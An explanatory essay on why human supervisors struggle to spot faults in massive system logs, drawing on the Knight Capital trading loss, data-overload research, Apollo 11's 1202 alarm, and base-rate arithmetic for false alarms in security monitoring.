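# Why human supervisors struggle to find faults in the vast records of automated systems

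## What monitoring software records and what a supervisor is asked to do

Monitoring means recording what a system does so that people can tell whether it is working. A trading platform, a cloud service or an AI agent records each order, request or step as it happens, and almost all of these records describe normal operation. The company that runs the system expects someone to use them to notice when the system goes wrong. People often miss the evidence of a fault even when it is in the records. A trading firm's failure in 2012 is an unusually well documented case.

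### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In one morning it lost more than $460 million because a technician had failed to update one server. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

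The fault was in SMARS, an order router. It split each customer's order, called the "parent" order, into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. It had to stop sending them once they had filled the parent order. Power Peg, an old feature of the router, had relied on a counter to stop at that point. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg.

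In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would begin on August 1. The code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. The technician failed to install the code on one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened at 9:30, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which sent child orders and, without its counter, kept sending them. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. The 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of others short.

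Some customers had sent orders for trading before the official opening, and the same missing update affected these orders. From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. According to the SEC, Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody used them after the opening either, while the technology team was looking for the cause.

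The SEC thought that a procedure for feeding these e-mails into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the incident. That seems right, but whoever read them would have had to know what Power Peg was, nine years after the firm stopped using it, and see why "disabled" indicated a problem with a feature that nobody wanted running. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty, which the SEC (2013) announced with the order.

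### Logs, metrics, traces and alarms

SMARS was an automated decision system, which is software that makes or carries out decisions without a person deciding each one. A fault occurs when such a system does something other than what its makers meant it to do. At Knight, the fault was that SMARS did not stop sending orders, and the missed server was the cause. The supervisor is the person who is supposed to notice a fault and step in. No single person had this role at Knight, where senior staff watched the firm's positions and the technology team dealt with the software.

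Telemetry is the data that a system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides tools for collecting it, distinguishes three main forms in its *Observability primer*.

A log is a time-ordered file of records, each usually a time stamp and a short message. The primer's sample record comes from a web server that was working normally and had begun to answer a request for a site's front page in February 2021.

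A metric is a number that sums up many events over a period, such as the share of requests that fail or the size of Knight's unwanted position. A metric takes a second to read but gives little hint of the cause of a problem.

A trace links the records of all the steps in one task. For a web page, these might include passing through a gateway, a service and a database. For an AI agent, they are its reasoning, its calls to other software and the results it got back. A trace of one of Knight's 212 orders would have made the fault easy to see by showing the customer's request next to the thousands of child orders that followed from it.

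An alarm (or alert) is a signal from a rule or a model that is meant to make a person look. The 97 e-mails were not alarms by this definition, although they contained the right information. Alarms can be false, and people who get many false ones have reason to take the next one less seriously.

*LogPilot* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, describes how these pieces fit together at large online services. Software computes a metric, such as the share of requests that succeed, and a rule raises an alarm if the one-minute average drops below 95%. The engineer on call then knows the symptom but usually not the cause. Using the details in the alarm (which service, what kind of failure, when), the engineer searches the stored logs and cuts billions of entries down to a manageable set. Those entries contain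 the identifiers of the failed requests, and the engineer can use an identifier to collect everything the various components recorded about that request.

The same paper cites an earlier finding that 93% of failures in distributed systems show up in logs. So the evidence is usually somewhere in the record, though Jiang and colleagues warn that logs can be incomplete or lack the critical event.

### Noticing, understanding and intervening

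A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, and intervene before the damage is done. These are separate tasks, and succeeding at the first does not guarantee the others. Knight's staff missed the problem before the market opened, and although they noticed it afterwards, the firm still lost the money.

At the start of trading, senior staff at Knight saw on PMON, the firm's main risk monitor, that the position was growing. It was in the "33 Account", which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. PMON raised no automatic alarms and did not display account limits, so the viewer had to remember that this account had a limit of $2 million. In heavy trading, PMON also ran late and showed wrong figures.

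Staff took much longer to understand the problem, because the 33 Account held positions from several sources and they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The technology team looked for the cause while the router went on trading. At one point it removed the new code from the seven servers where that code was working properly. The old Power Peg code then handled flagged orders on those servers too, so more customer orders made the router send orders endlessly, and the losses accelerated.

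PMON had no connection to the entry of orders, so no limit on it could stop the router. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and the SEC faulted it for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so someone who shut the router off on first seeing that position, without a diagnosis or any knowledge of Power Peg, would probably have saved most of the money. But they would also have been acting on a suspicion to cut off a router that carried one percent or more of all US share trading, and people hesitate to do that unless someone has told them beforehand that they may.

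Telemetry helps with some of these tasks more than others. Metrics and alarms are mostly useful for noticing faults, while logs and traces mostly help a supervisor understand them. To intervene, a supervisor needs a switch and the authority to use it, which better logs don't provide.

### How long it would take to read everything

Somebody could have read all 97 e-mails in the almost 90 minutes before the opening. Even at 100 words each, they would have taken about 40 minutes. But reading everything doesn't work as a general policy, because automated systems produce more records than supervisors have time to read.

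Suppose that a system writes a million records a day, that each is 15 words long, and that people read 240 words a minute, going through each record once and never stopping to think:

- 1,000,000 records × 15 words = 15 million words
- 15 million words ÷ 240 words a minute = 62,500 minutes, or about 1,040 hours
- 1,040 hours ÷ 8 hours a shift = 130 people

The reading speed is realistic for ordinary prose. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. He also reports Ronald Carver's older estimate of 650 words a minute for scanning, which means looking through a text for particular words. A faster speed would reduce the workforce needed, but not by enough to make the policy workable.

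| Way of reading | Words a minute | Hours for one day's records | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower adult reader | 175 | 1,429 | 179 |
| Average | 238 | 1,050 | 131 |
| Faster adult reader | 300 | 833 | 104 |
| Scanning | 650 | 385 | 48 |

Scanning also requires supervisors to know what to look for. They would have thought to search for "Power Peg", for example, only if they already suspected it.

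A million records a day is a moderate figure. In *Loghub* (2020), a public collection of logs for research, the Thunderbird supercomputer averaged about 870,000 messages a day over 244 days. A storage cluster of 203 machines running test workloads wrote 11.2 million messages in under 39 hours, or nearly 7 million a day. A Linux system in the collection wrote only about a hundred a day, which one person could easily read.

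The assumption of 15 words is more doubtful, and it errs on the low side. *DeLog* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on log compression, compared log entries in public datasets with entries from ByteDance's own cloud services. The public entries averaged between 86 and 139 characters, or roughly 15 to 23 words at six characters per word, including the space. The ByteDance entries averaged between about 1,260 and 2,290 characters. At that length, a million records would need some 1,800 to 3,300 readers instead of 130. Log entries are also full of identifiers, addresses and error codes, which people read more slowly than ordinary prose.

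The calculation also assumes that the readers have a whole day, but Knight had only 45 minutes. If its router had written one 15-word record for each of the 4 million trades, about 5,600 people would have had to read nonstop to keep up. Each would have read about 700 records, most of which would have looked like ordinary trades.

The largest operators produce more logs than people could read. ByteDance's cloud platform generates hundreds of petabytes a day, according to Yu and colleagues, and a petabyte is a million gigabytes. If each character takes up one byte, reading even 100 petabytes in a day would take about 145 billion people.

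Storing and processing so much data is expensive even if nobody looks at it. Splunk, a monitoring vendor owned by the network equipment maker Cisco, had Oxford Economics survey 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries in February and March 2026. In Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026*, published in October 2026, 57% of them said that their telemetry cost more than the infrastructure it monitored. Half had received a surprise telemetry bill this year, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*. These figures are self-reported and unaudited, and Splunk benefits if companies believe they need better control of their monitoring. Still, a monitoring vendor gains little by exaggerating how much monitoring costs, so I would not dismiss the figure.

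ITPro's *Enterprises are being stung by unexpected AI bills* reported that about a third of respondents in the British part of the survey said surprise bills had led them to collect less data or keep it for a shorter time.

Cost is only one reason to record less. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Amazon's cloud division advises customers to limit excessive logging partly because it makes important events harder to detect. A fuller record therefore does not necessarily leave a supervisor better informed.

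In practice, supervisors read only the tiny share of the record that an alarm directs them to or that they think to search for. Knight's staff had the 97 e-mails in their inboxes for up to an hour and a half but no particular reason to open them. Access to the record is not enough, even for a supervisor who is competent, has every permission and knows that a fault is possible.

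## Data overload and its three diagnoses

Staff at Knight had the evidence in their inboxes but could not use it. People in control rooms, cockpits and intelligence agencies often have the same problem, which researchers call data overload. They have far more data than they can take in, and find it extremely hard to pick out the small part that matters and piece it together to understand the situation.

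Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, asked why data overload keeps coming back after each advance in technology. They work in cognitive engineering, the study of how people think and act when they run complex machines. Their report, written for the US Air Force, draws on earlier studies of space mission control, airliner cockpits, nuclear control rooms and operating theatres. They start from what they call the data availability paradox. Computers give people access to more and more data, but people don't get correspondingly better at interpreting it. The same people who want more access in principle complain that they can't find what they need. The report quotes a 1983 paper on nuclear control rooms, which describes data that was "physically available" but "not operationally effective". Woods and colleagues say that most accident investigations contain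 a similar description.

Woods, Patterson and Roth sort the usual explanations for data overload into three diagnoses: there is too much on the display (clutter), there is too much to read in the time available (workload), or nobody can tell beforehand which data will be informative (significance). Each diagnosis suggests a different remedy. In the journal version of their paper (2002), they argue that technology has made overload worse whenever designers treated the first two problems and ignored the third.

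### Clutter

In the early 1980s, designers of computer displays thought overload came from crowded screens. They asked how much data a person can take in at once and wrote guidelines to keep displays below that amount. Under one guideline, the ideal screen had 18% of its pixels lit. Other designers moved less important data to secondary screens, or sorted everything into two or three levels of importance and made only the top level prominent.

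Counting pixels is the wrong way to measure data overload, because people see objects rather than pixels. The psychologist Max Wertheimer wrote in 1923 that he could in theory count 327 shades of brightness and colour through his window, but that he saw a house, trees and sky. Extra marks on a display can therefore make it easier to read if they help the viewer group things. When data is moved to another screen, the operator still has to find it by paging through displays one at a time.

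The more serious objection is that the designer will sometimes hide the data the operator needs. Woods and colleagues mention a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult because the decisive reading is one that usually doesn't matter. They also describe the civil war in Zaire in 1997, when an opposition figure named Kabila unexpectedly emerged as leader of the rebels. His old ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda helped to explain his rise, but until then an analyst would have had good reason to discard reports about them. Users can always call up the hidden data, as designers point out, but they first have to suspect that it matters.

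The report calls this approach "utterly incapable" of dealing with the problem, which seems too strong. If a program writes the same record twice, deleting one copy loses nothing and makes the rest easier to search. The objection applies once a designer removes records that are merely unimportant on average.

### Workload

One intelligence analyst had 24 hours to report everything known about command and control structures in Somalia, a country that nobody at the agency had been following. A keyword search returned 42,000 documents. The analyst could scan about 15,000 a day, so scanning them all would have taken almost three days. *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999) uses this case as an example of a workload bottleneck. Needing 130 people to read a million log records a day is another example. The obvious remedy is to have software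 do some of the reading by searching, ranking, summarizing or watching for particular events.

Woods and colleagues agree that people need such software but deny that it is enough, partly because people then have to supervise the software too. In airliner cockpits, automation meant to reduce pilots' work often created new tasks when they were busiest, and pilots found themselves asking what it was doing and what it would do next.

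The other reason is that the software also has to work out what matters. In the mid-1980s, engineers connected diagnostic programs to live sensor data. Before that, people had picked out the significant findings and given the programs only those. Without this help, the programs started a full diagnosis every time any reading changed, and they immediately bogged down. To make them usable, the engineers had to add a layer that picked out unexpected changes, or an unexpected lack of change, using a model of what was affecting the machinery at the time.

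### Significance

Woods, Patterson and colleagues (2002) favour the diagnosis that treats data overload mainly as a problem of selecting relevant data. In a shorter version written with Klaus Christoffersen, they point out that if people already knew which data were relevant, overload would only be a search problem. Search can be difficult too, but working out which data to examine while the situation is changing is harder.

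Their remedy is to organize displays around a model of the process that shows what its parts are for, how they depend on each other and what normally happens, so that departures from the expected course stand out. At Knight, such a display might have put the number of shares each customer had ordered next to the number the router had traded. Its designer would have needed to know what an order router is supposed to do, but not to foresee that Power Peg would be reactivated.

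Woods and colleagues list several weaknesses of this remedy. Someone has to design each display from scratch for its setting. The model behind it may be wrong for the situation, and the operator may have no way to tell. When the data are uncertain and a mistake would be serious, experts tend to go back to the raw data anyway. A model also covers only the relationships its designer chose to include, so the designer still has to predict what will matter, though this problem is milder because a device such as a router has far fewer purposes than ways to fail.

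### Why the same record can mean different things

As Apollo 11's lunar module descended towards the moon in July 1969, an alarm went off and the computer displayed the code 1202. Several people in mission control asked what that was. Michael Collins, in orbit overhead, didn't know either. Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11* reproduces his account, in which he was still looking through his checklist for the entry, which read "executive overflow", when Houston told the crew to carry on.

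NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal* explains what had happened. The computer needed a free block of memory, called a core set, for each job it scheduled, and it raised alarm 1202 when none were left. Somebody had left the rendezvous radar's switches in the wrong configuration, so the computer kept scheduling jobs to process radar data that did not exist. The computer dealt with the shortage by dropping low-priority tasks.

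The right response to an alarm depended on its history and on the rest of the spacecraft, so knowing its definition was not enough to decide whether to land. Woods and colleagues quote the rules that the controllers had written for themselves. The controllers could ignore an alarm of this sort if it happened once, or if it kept happening but the other indicators were fine. If it kept happening and the other indicators were not fine, they had to abort. A few alarms required an abort the first time they occurred.

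The controllers had these rules only because they had recently made a mistake in training. On July 5, the simulation supervisor Richard Koos triggered a 1201, a closely related alarm, during a practice landing. Steve Bales, the guidance controller, could not identify it and aborted. Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* recounts that Koos reprimanded the team and gave them four more hours of training on program alarms the next day. Bales's colleague Jack Garman then wrote out the alarms and the correct responses by hand, according to Monash Lens' *Koos control* (2019). Fifteen days after the failed simulation, many of the same people saw a similar alarm and knew they could continue.

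Woods and colleagues call this context sensitivity. A record's meaning depends on what else is happening, what could be happening, what came before, and what the observer expects or wants to happen. They illustrate this with the message "valve X is closed" from an industrial plant. The valve is on path A, one of the routes the plant can use to supply reservoir H.

| What else the operator knows | What the message means | Sensible response |
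|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One part is in a certain position | Note it |
| The valve should be open in the current mode | The part is in the wrong position | Open it |
| Path A runs through the valve | The plant could not supply H this way if it had to | Restore the path or plan without it |
| The plant is trying to supply H through path A now | The flow to H is disturbed | Repair the flow or deal with the shortage |
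| Another path is supplying H, or H doesn't matter at the moment | Very little | Work on something more urgent |

An alarm's meaning also depends on the operator's train of thought. A new alarm during normal running is a first sign of trouble, but one that comes while the operator is carrying out a repair may mean that the diagnosis behind the repair is wrong.

Knight's e-mails fit the same pattern. Someone who knew only that the feature was obsolete would have found "Power Peg disabled" reassuring, but someone who also knew about the reused flag would have taken it as a sign of an emergency.

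This is easy to overlook after an accident, because by then everyone knows the context. An investigator can search Knight's mail for "Power Peg", find all the messages and wonder how anybody missed them. Woods and colleagues argue that hindsight hides the task people fail at, which is narrowing down the data before they know the answer. Hindsight also makes the remedy look simpler than it is. A firm that followed the SEC's advice and fed every automatic e-mail into its monitoring would still need a way to decide which ones deserved attention.

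### How an astronomer found the "Wow!" signal

People can find an unforeseen signal in a mass of figures, even though the meaning of data depends heavily on context. In August 1977, Jerry Ehman was looking through printouts from an Ohio radio observatory that was searching for signals from extraterrestrial civilizations. He marked six characters in one column, 6EQUJ5, and wrote "Wow!" in the margin.

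To anyone else, the page looks like random digits and letters. Woods and colleagues reprint an explanation by Ehman's colleague John Kraus. The printout had 50 columns, one for each radio channel, and the computer added a new row every 12 seconds. Each character showed how many standard deviations the signal was above the background noise. A blank meant zero. Letters represented values above 9 so that each would fit in a single space, with A for 10, B for 11 and so on up to Z for 35. Any value above 4 or 5 was worth a look, and Ehman's six characters stood for 6, 14, 26, 30, 19 and 5.

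A source fixed among the stars drifts through a telescope's beam as the earth turns, and its signal grows and fades in a curve that depends on the antenna. The numbers matched that curve within the error of measurement, so the source was very probably in the sky and not on the ground. The signal appeared in only one channel, so it covered a narrow band of frequencies. The telescope had two beams and should have picked up a steady source twice, a few minutes apart, but it picked up this signal only once. The team listened to the same region for weeks and never detected it again.

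Ehman's success depended on knowing what years of noise looked like, how the antenna behaved, and what sort of signal might come from another civilization. It also depended on the printout's layout, which his colleague Bob Dixon had designed. The computer had already compared every reading with the background. Quiet moments left blanks or small digits, and because each channel had its own column, a source passing overhead left a vertical run of characters that he could see at a glance. If the telescope ran around the clock, the printout could hold 360,000 readings a day (50 channels, 300 rows an hour, 24 hours), and hardly any of them would have needed a second look.

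The example shows less than it might seem to, because the observatory existed to find signals of roughly this kind, though nobody could have predicted this one. A program that flagged values above 5 would have caught it too. The discovery of pulsars, which the paper mentions in passing, is a better example. Radio astronomers noticed an odd pattern in their data that turned out to come from a natural phenomenon nobody had known about. Woods and colleagues also concede that this sort of success is fragile, because it requires people with years of practice, and even they often miss things.

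### Organization and observability

Dixon's printout illustrates the authors' principle that "organization precedes selectivity". People can attend only to something that already stands out as a unit, such as a house, a tree or a run of characters in a column. Computer systems usually present data in units convenient for collecting and storing it. In software, this unit is the log record, and a long list of records is about as helpful as a list of Wertheimer's 327 shades. Grouping the records by task into traces is one way to give a supervisor larger units to choose from.

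The paper also distinguishes observability from availability. Data are available if they exist and a person can get at them. Observability depends on how much work it takes to extract meaning from them. Knight's risk monitor made the firm's growing position available but didn't show the account's limit next to it, so observability was poor even for people who were looking at the figure.

Woods and colleagues propose testing a display by whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. A search box fails this test almost by definition, because it returns only what the user thought to ask for. Dixon's printout passes, at least for a trained reader. The test is harder to apply before an accident than after one, because someone has to invent faults that users don't expect before a designer can try the display on them. Koos invented such a fault for Apollo when he chose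 an alarm that the controllers had never studied.

### Ten analysts and an exploding rocket

The team then watched professionals deal with overload. In *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) asked ten intelligence analysts to find out when and why the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, blew up, and what the immediate effects were. The rocket had veered off course and exploded less than a minute after lift-off on June 4, 1996. Its engineers had reused software from the slower Ariane 4, and one velocity figure was too large for the space the software had reserved for it.

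The analysts had between 7 and 30 years of experience, but none specialized in this subject. They worked in sessions of three to four hours with about 2,000 documents, mostly press reports. About 60% of the documents dealt directly with the accident, and the researchers had marked nine as especially informative. The analysts had tools like those they used at work: keyword search, lists of titles and dates, and a text editor. They thought aloud and finished with a spoken briefing. The researchers left two analysts out of the results, one who had investigated a different satellite failure and one who would not continue without a printer.

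The remaining eight all worked in much the same way. They added keywords until the search returned a number of documents that seemed manageable, between 22 and 419. They opened between 4 and 29 of these and relied heavily on only one to four. All eight missed some of the nine best documents, and they had no way of knowing it. The researchers then compared the four analysts who had relied on at least one of the best documents with the four who had not:

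| Average per analyst | Relied on at least one of the best documents | Relied on none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 10.5 | 11 |
| Minutes spent | 78 | 32 |
| Documents opened | 22 | 7 |
| Wrong statements in the briefing (group total) | 0 | 6 |

The fuller account by Patterson and colleagues also lists one wrong statement for the better group, about the satellites the rocket was carrying, but does not count it in its totals.

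The six errors had several sources. One analyst assumed that insurance would pay for the satellites, as is common, but it did not in this case. A second analyst repeated a mistaken technical explanation from a press report and also said that the satellite programme was over. That had been a reasonable prediction the day after the accident, but later reports, which the analyst never opened, described plans to rebuild one satellite and eventually all four. The second analyst made three of the six wrong statements and was "very confident" because "everybody agrees", despite having opened two documents that disagreed about why the rocket swerved. The analyst showed no sign of having noticed the disagreement.

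The study can't show that longer reading caused the better briefings, because it had only eight participants and the researchers grouped them after seeing how they had worked. More careful analysts may both read more and make fewer mistakes. One of the four quicker analysts spent 27 minutes on the task and made no errors. The study is more useful for its detailed record of how individual mistakes happened.

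### Would unlimited reading time solve the problem?

Of the two groups, the analysts who read more got it right. This could support the view that the significance problem is really a workload problem, and that perhaps people would miss nothing if they had time to read everything.

One analyst's mistake both supports this view and shows its limits. The analyst, who had 18 years of experience, opened an article that attributed the accident to a software failure but made no comment on it. The article was mainly about the next launch, and Patterson and colleagues allow that the analyst may have skipped the sentence about the software. The analyst then read a report from the day after the accident, which described how the exhaust nozzles had swivelled and broken off, and told the researchers in the briefing that the cause was mechanical. When they asked what it would take to be more confident,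 the analyst kept reading and reopened the first article, again without comment. The analyst said "uhoh" and corrected the mistake only after a different article had described the software problem in detail. On a third look at the first article, the analyst noticed that it also attributed the accident to software.

More time fixed the error because it led the analyst to another document that made the meaning of the decisive sentence clear. That sentence had been on the analyst's screen twice before it registered, and rereading the same material had not been enough.

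The analysts also had time left. They stopped after 24 to 96 minutes of a three-to-four-hour session because they thought they had answered the question. The one who made three errors stopped after looking at the remaining titles and deciding that they would add nothing new. That was a judgment about significance, and a later deadline would not have changed it. However, the analysts were treating this as a quick and not very important request, and several said they would check more for a more important briefing.

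Cases with almost nothing to read show most clearly that the two problems are separate. The 1202 alarm was four digits long. Bales could have studied the 1201 in the simulation for an hour without learning whether to abort, because the answer depended on knowledge that was not on the display. The reverse also happens. An engineer who knows the exact identifier of a failed request may have billions of records to search, but a computer can search them.

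Unlimited time would have to include time to think and to look things up, and even then the work grows quickly with the number of records. If the meaning of a record depends on other records, a supervisor has to compare them. A million records form about 500 billion pairs, and comparing them all at one pair a second would take a person nearly 16,000 years. Many faults show up only in combinations of more than two records. Someone with endless time, a perfect memory and a full understanding of the system would presumably find every fault that the records reveal, but no real supervisor has any of these. More reading time helps mostly because it lets people gather context, and a supervisor who already has the context needs much less time.

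Woods and colleagues thought that designers should learn from people, "the only extant competence model", because no other known system could pick out what was interesting when that depended on context. This claim was fair in 1998 but is much weaker now that language models can read a log together with a description of the system and explain why a particular entry matters. Woods and colleagues also argued more broadly that every reader with finite resources, human or machine, has to take context into account, and that argument doesn't depend on the earlier claim. An AI system that read Knight's e-mails without knowing about the reused flag would have been no better placed than the staff.

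## Rare faults and false alarms

Supervisors who can't read all the records rely on alarms to show them which ones to check. That works only if a fair share of the alarms point to real faults. When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector classifies almost every record correctly.

Much of the research comes from computer security, where people look for intrusions instead of faults but the arithmetic is the same. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) starts with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who don't. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

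Out of a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test finds 99 of them. It also gives a positive result for 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. So 99 of the 10,098 positive results are correct.

### Precision and Bayes' theorem

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that point to a real fault, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate. It depends on three other rates. The base rate is the share of all cases that are faulty (1 in 10,000 in the example). The detection rate is the share of faulty cases that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags.

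The formula follows from working out in two ways how many cases are both faulty and flagged:

- share that is faulty and flagged = base rate × detection rate
- share that is faulty and flagged = share flagged × precision

Both lines describe the same cases, so precision equals the base rate times the detection rate, divided by the share flagged. Every flagged case is either faulty or normal, which gives the share flagged, and the result is Bayes' theorem:

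- precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

For rare faults, it is often easier to compare true alarms with false ones:

- true alarms per false alarm = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × detection rate ÷ false alarm rate

### A million records and two intrusions

Axelsson applied the formula to a small computer installation with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It produces a million audit records a day and has one security officer, who probably has other duties too. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated, from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in logs, that each would affect ten records. That makes 20 intrusive records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

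Suppose the detector flags all 20 faulty records and wrongly flags only one normal record in 1,000. There are 999,980 normal records, so the officer gets about 1,000 false alarms and 20 true ones, a precision of 2%. Raising the precision to 67% would require a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the detector flags all 20 | Precision if it flags 14 | Precision if it flags 10 |
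|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% | 93% | 91% |

Raising the detection rate does little to increase the share of alarms that are real. A detector that already flags half of the intrusive records can at most double its true alarms, by flagging all of them. There is no similar limit on reducing the false alarm rate, and each tenfold cut removes nine tenths of the false alarms. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate can be no higher than the detection rate divided by 50,000.

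The detection rate still matters for catching intrusions. Axelsson also calculated that a record that raises no alarm has a more than 99.99% chance of being harmless, whatever the detection rate, so he saw no cause for concern. But this figure offers little reassurance, because a detector that never raised an alarm would also score 99.998% while missing both intrusions every day.

### Why people misjudge the result

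Axelsson admits that the medical example surprised him too. People tend to ignore the base rate, and his title refers to this fallacy. "99% accurate" describes how the test performs on people whose condition the doctor already knows. The patient wants to know how often a positive result is right, which also depends on how many of the people tested are healthy.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% also sounds small when the number of records is left out. Axelsson therefore recommends comparing the false alarms with the number of intrusions expected. In his example of a million records, a 0.1% rate means fifty false alarms for every true one, a figure that is much harder to misread.

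He didn't expect the problem to go away, because faster computers would write more records while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly. If the installation wrote ten million records a day and intrusions still affected only 20 of them, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would give a precision of 17% instead of 67%. More logging doesn't lower precision in this way if the extra records also show more of each intrusion.

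### The cost of a stricter detector

Engineers can usually cut false alarms by making a detector stricter, but then it also misses more real faults. Axelsson illustrates this with a rule that classifies everything with a large red nose as a clown. The rule finds every clown, but it also finds Rudolph the reindeer, and any change that excludes Rudolph risks excluding some clowns.

Security teams often narrow their detection rules by adding exceptions. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of these rules. One rule raises an alarm when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of the antivirus program Defender. Defender upgrades also remove and re-add its tasks, so in 2022 a maintainer exempted accounts that belong to machines rather than people. The exception was reasonable,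 but an attacker who deletes the tasks through such an account no longer sets off the rule.

People added exceptions 5.4 times as often as they removed them, and 87% of the exceptions were still in force three years later. False alarms give engineers a reason to add an exception, but nobody has a similar reason to remove one. A team that keeps adding exceptions may see its precision improve without noticing that its rules detect less.

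Axelsson compared his required false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with published tests of detectors. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times higher, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. A few came close to the requirement. One of these was among the detectors tested on a simulated network, where detection rates fell sharply for new attacks. These results are all more than 25 years old, and records from a working security team are better evidence.

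### Four years of alarms at a supercomputing centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained such records from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois for *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* The centre has more than 17,000 active users and a security team of nine. Its network monitoring tool raised 115.6 million alarms on the 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022 for which the researchers had data.

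They sorted the 14.4 million alarms from December 2020 onwards by cause:

| Cause | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attempts that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Harmless events that matched a rule ("benign triggers") | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

About one alarm in 13,000 came from a successful attack, far below the 2% in Axelsson's example. Some of the unknown alarms may have been attacks that nobody found, but even if 1% were, real attacks would make up only about a quarter of a percent of all alarms.

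Software automatically blocked the source of the trouble for 45% of the alarms, which left the team almost 13,800 a day. If all nine members had worked eight hours every day and done nothing else, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alarm.

The overall precision does not show how much the alarms differ. One attack accounts for 1,101 of the 1,114 true alarms. At 3:42 a.m. on November 10, 2021, the attacker got into a server through a database account with no password. Two minutes later the server started scanning other computers, and the alarms began. An analyst recognized the attack at 7:11 and cut the server off. In another case, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency on the centre's computers. The team caught it even though only one of that day's 24,921 alarms was relevant. The centre had written new rules for this kind of activity after an earlier mining case.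 A specific rule can have high precision even if the alarms as a whole do not, and a supervisor who knows which rules are reliable can start with those.

Fewer false alarms would not have helped the team catch every attack. Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant alarm. Users noticed two of these, and the team learned of the other two from outside the monitoring tool. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password and takes a few documents looks much like a researcher logging in from abroad.

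Yang and colleagues studied only one centre, which is unusually open to outside connections, and they had only its network alarms. But the problem also occurs elsewhere. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on using language models to investigate attacks, reports thousands of raw alarms a day at a working security centre in December 2025. More than half of the alarms in a sample of 596 were of a kind new to that centre, so the analysts had no earlier case to compare them with. An analyst needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alarm. At that speed, 21 to 43 people would need a full working day to investigate the 1,020 alarms in Axelsson's 2% case, and they would find two intrusions. Analysts presumably dismiss familiar alarms much faster, but a team that does this routinely can also dismiss a real one.

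AI tools may change these numbers, but most of the evidence so far comes from laboratory tests. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of such tools, concludes that validation in working security centres has lagged behind improvements in the algorithms.

### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

Another objection is that many "false" alarms are correct. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security-centre workers and interviewed 21, from seven centres. The title comes from one lead analyst's estimate that 99% of the alarms were false positives, though the team still had to look at them. Other participants' figures varied, with one survey participant reporting a real threat in 1 of every 100 alarms investigated and another in 50 of every 200.

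When the researchers asked people what they meant by a false positive, several distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. A false alarm in this narrow sense comes from a rule that reports a security event that did not happen. A benign trigger comes from a rule that worked as intended, on an event that has a legitimate explanation. For example, many companies run old versions of Java, despite their known security holes, because some program needs them. A rule that reports these versions correctly identifies a problem the company already knows about.

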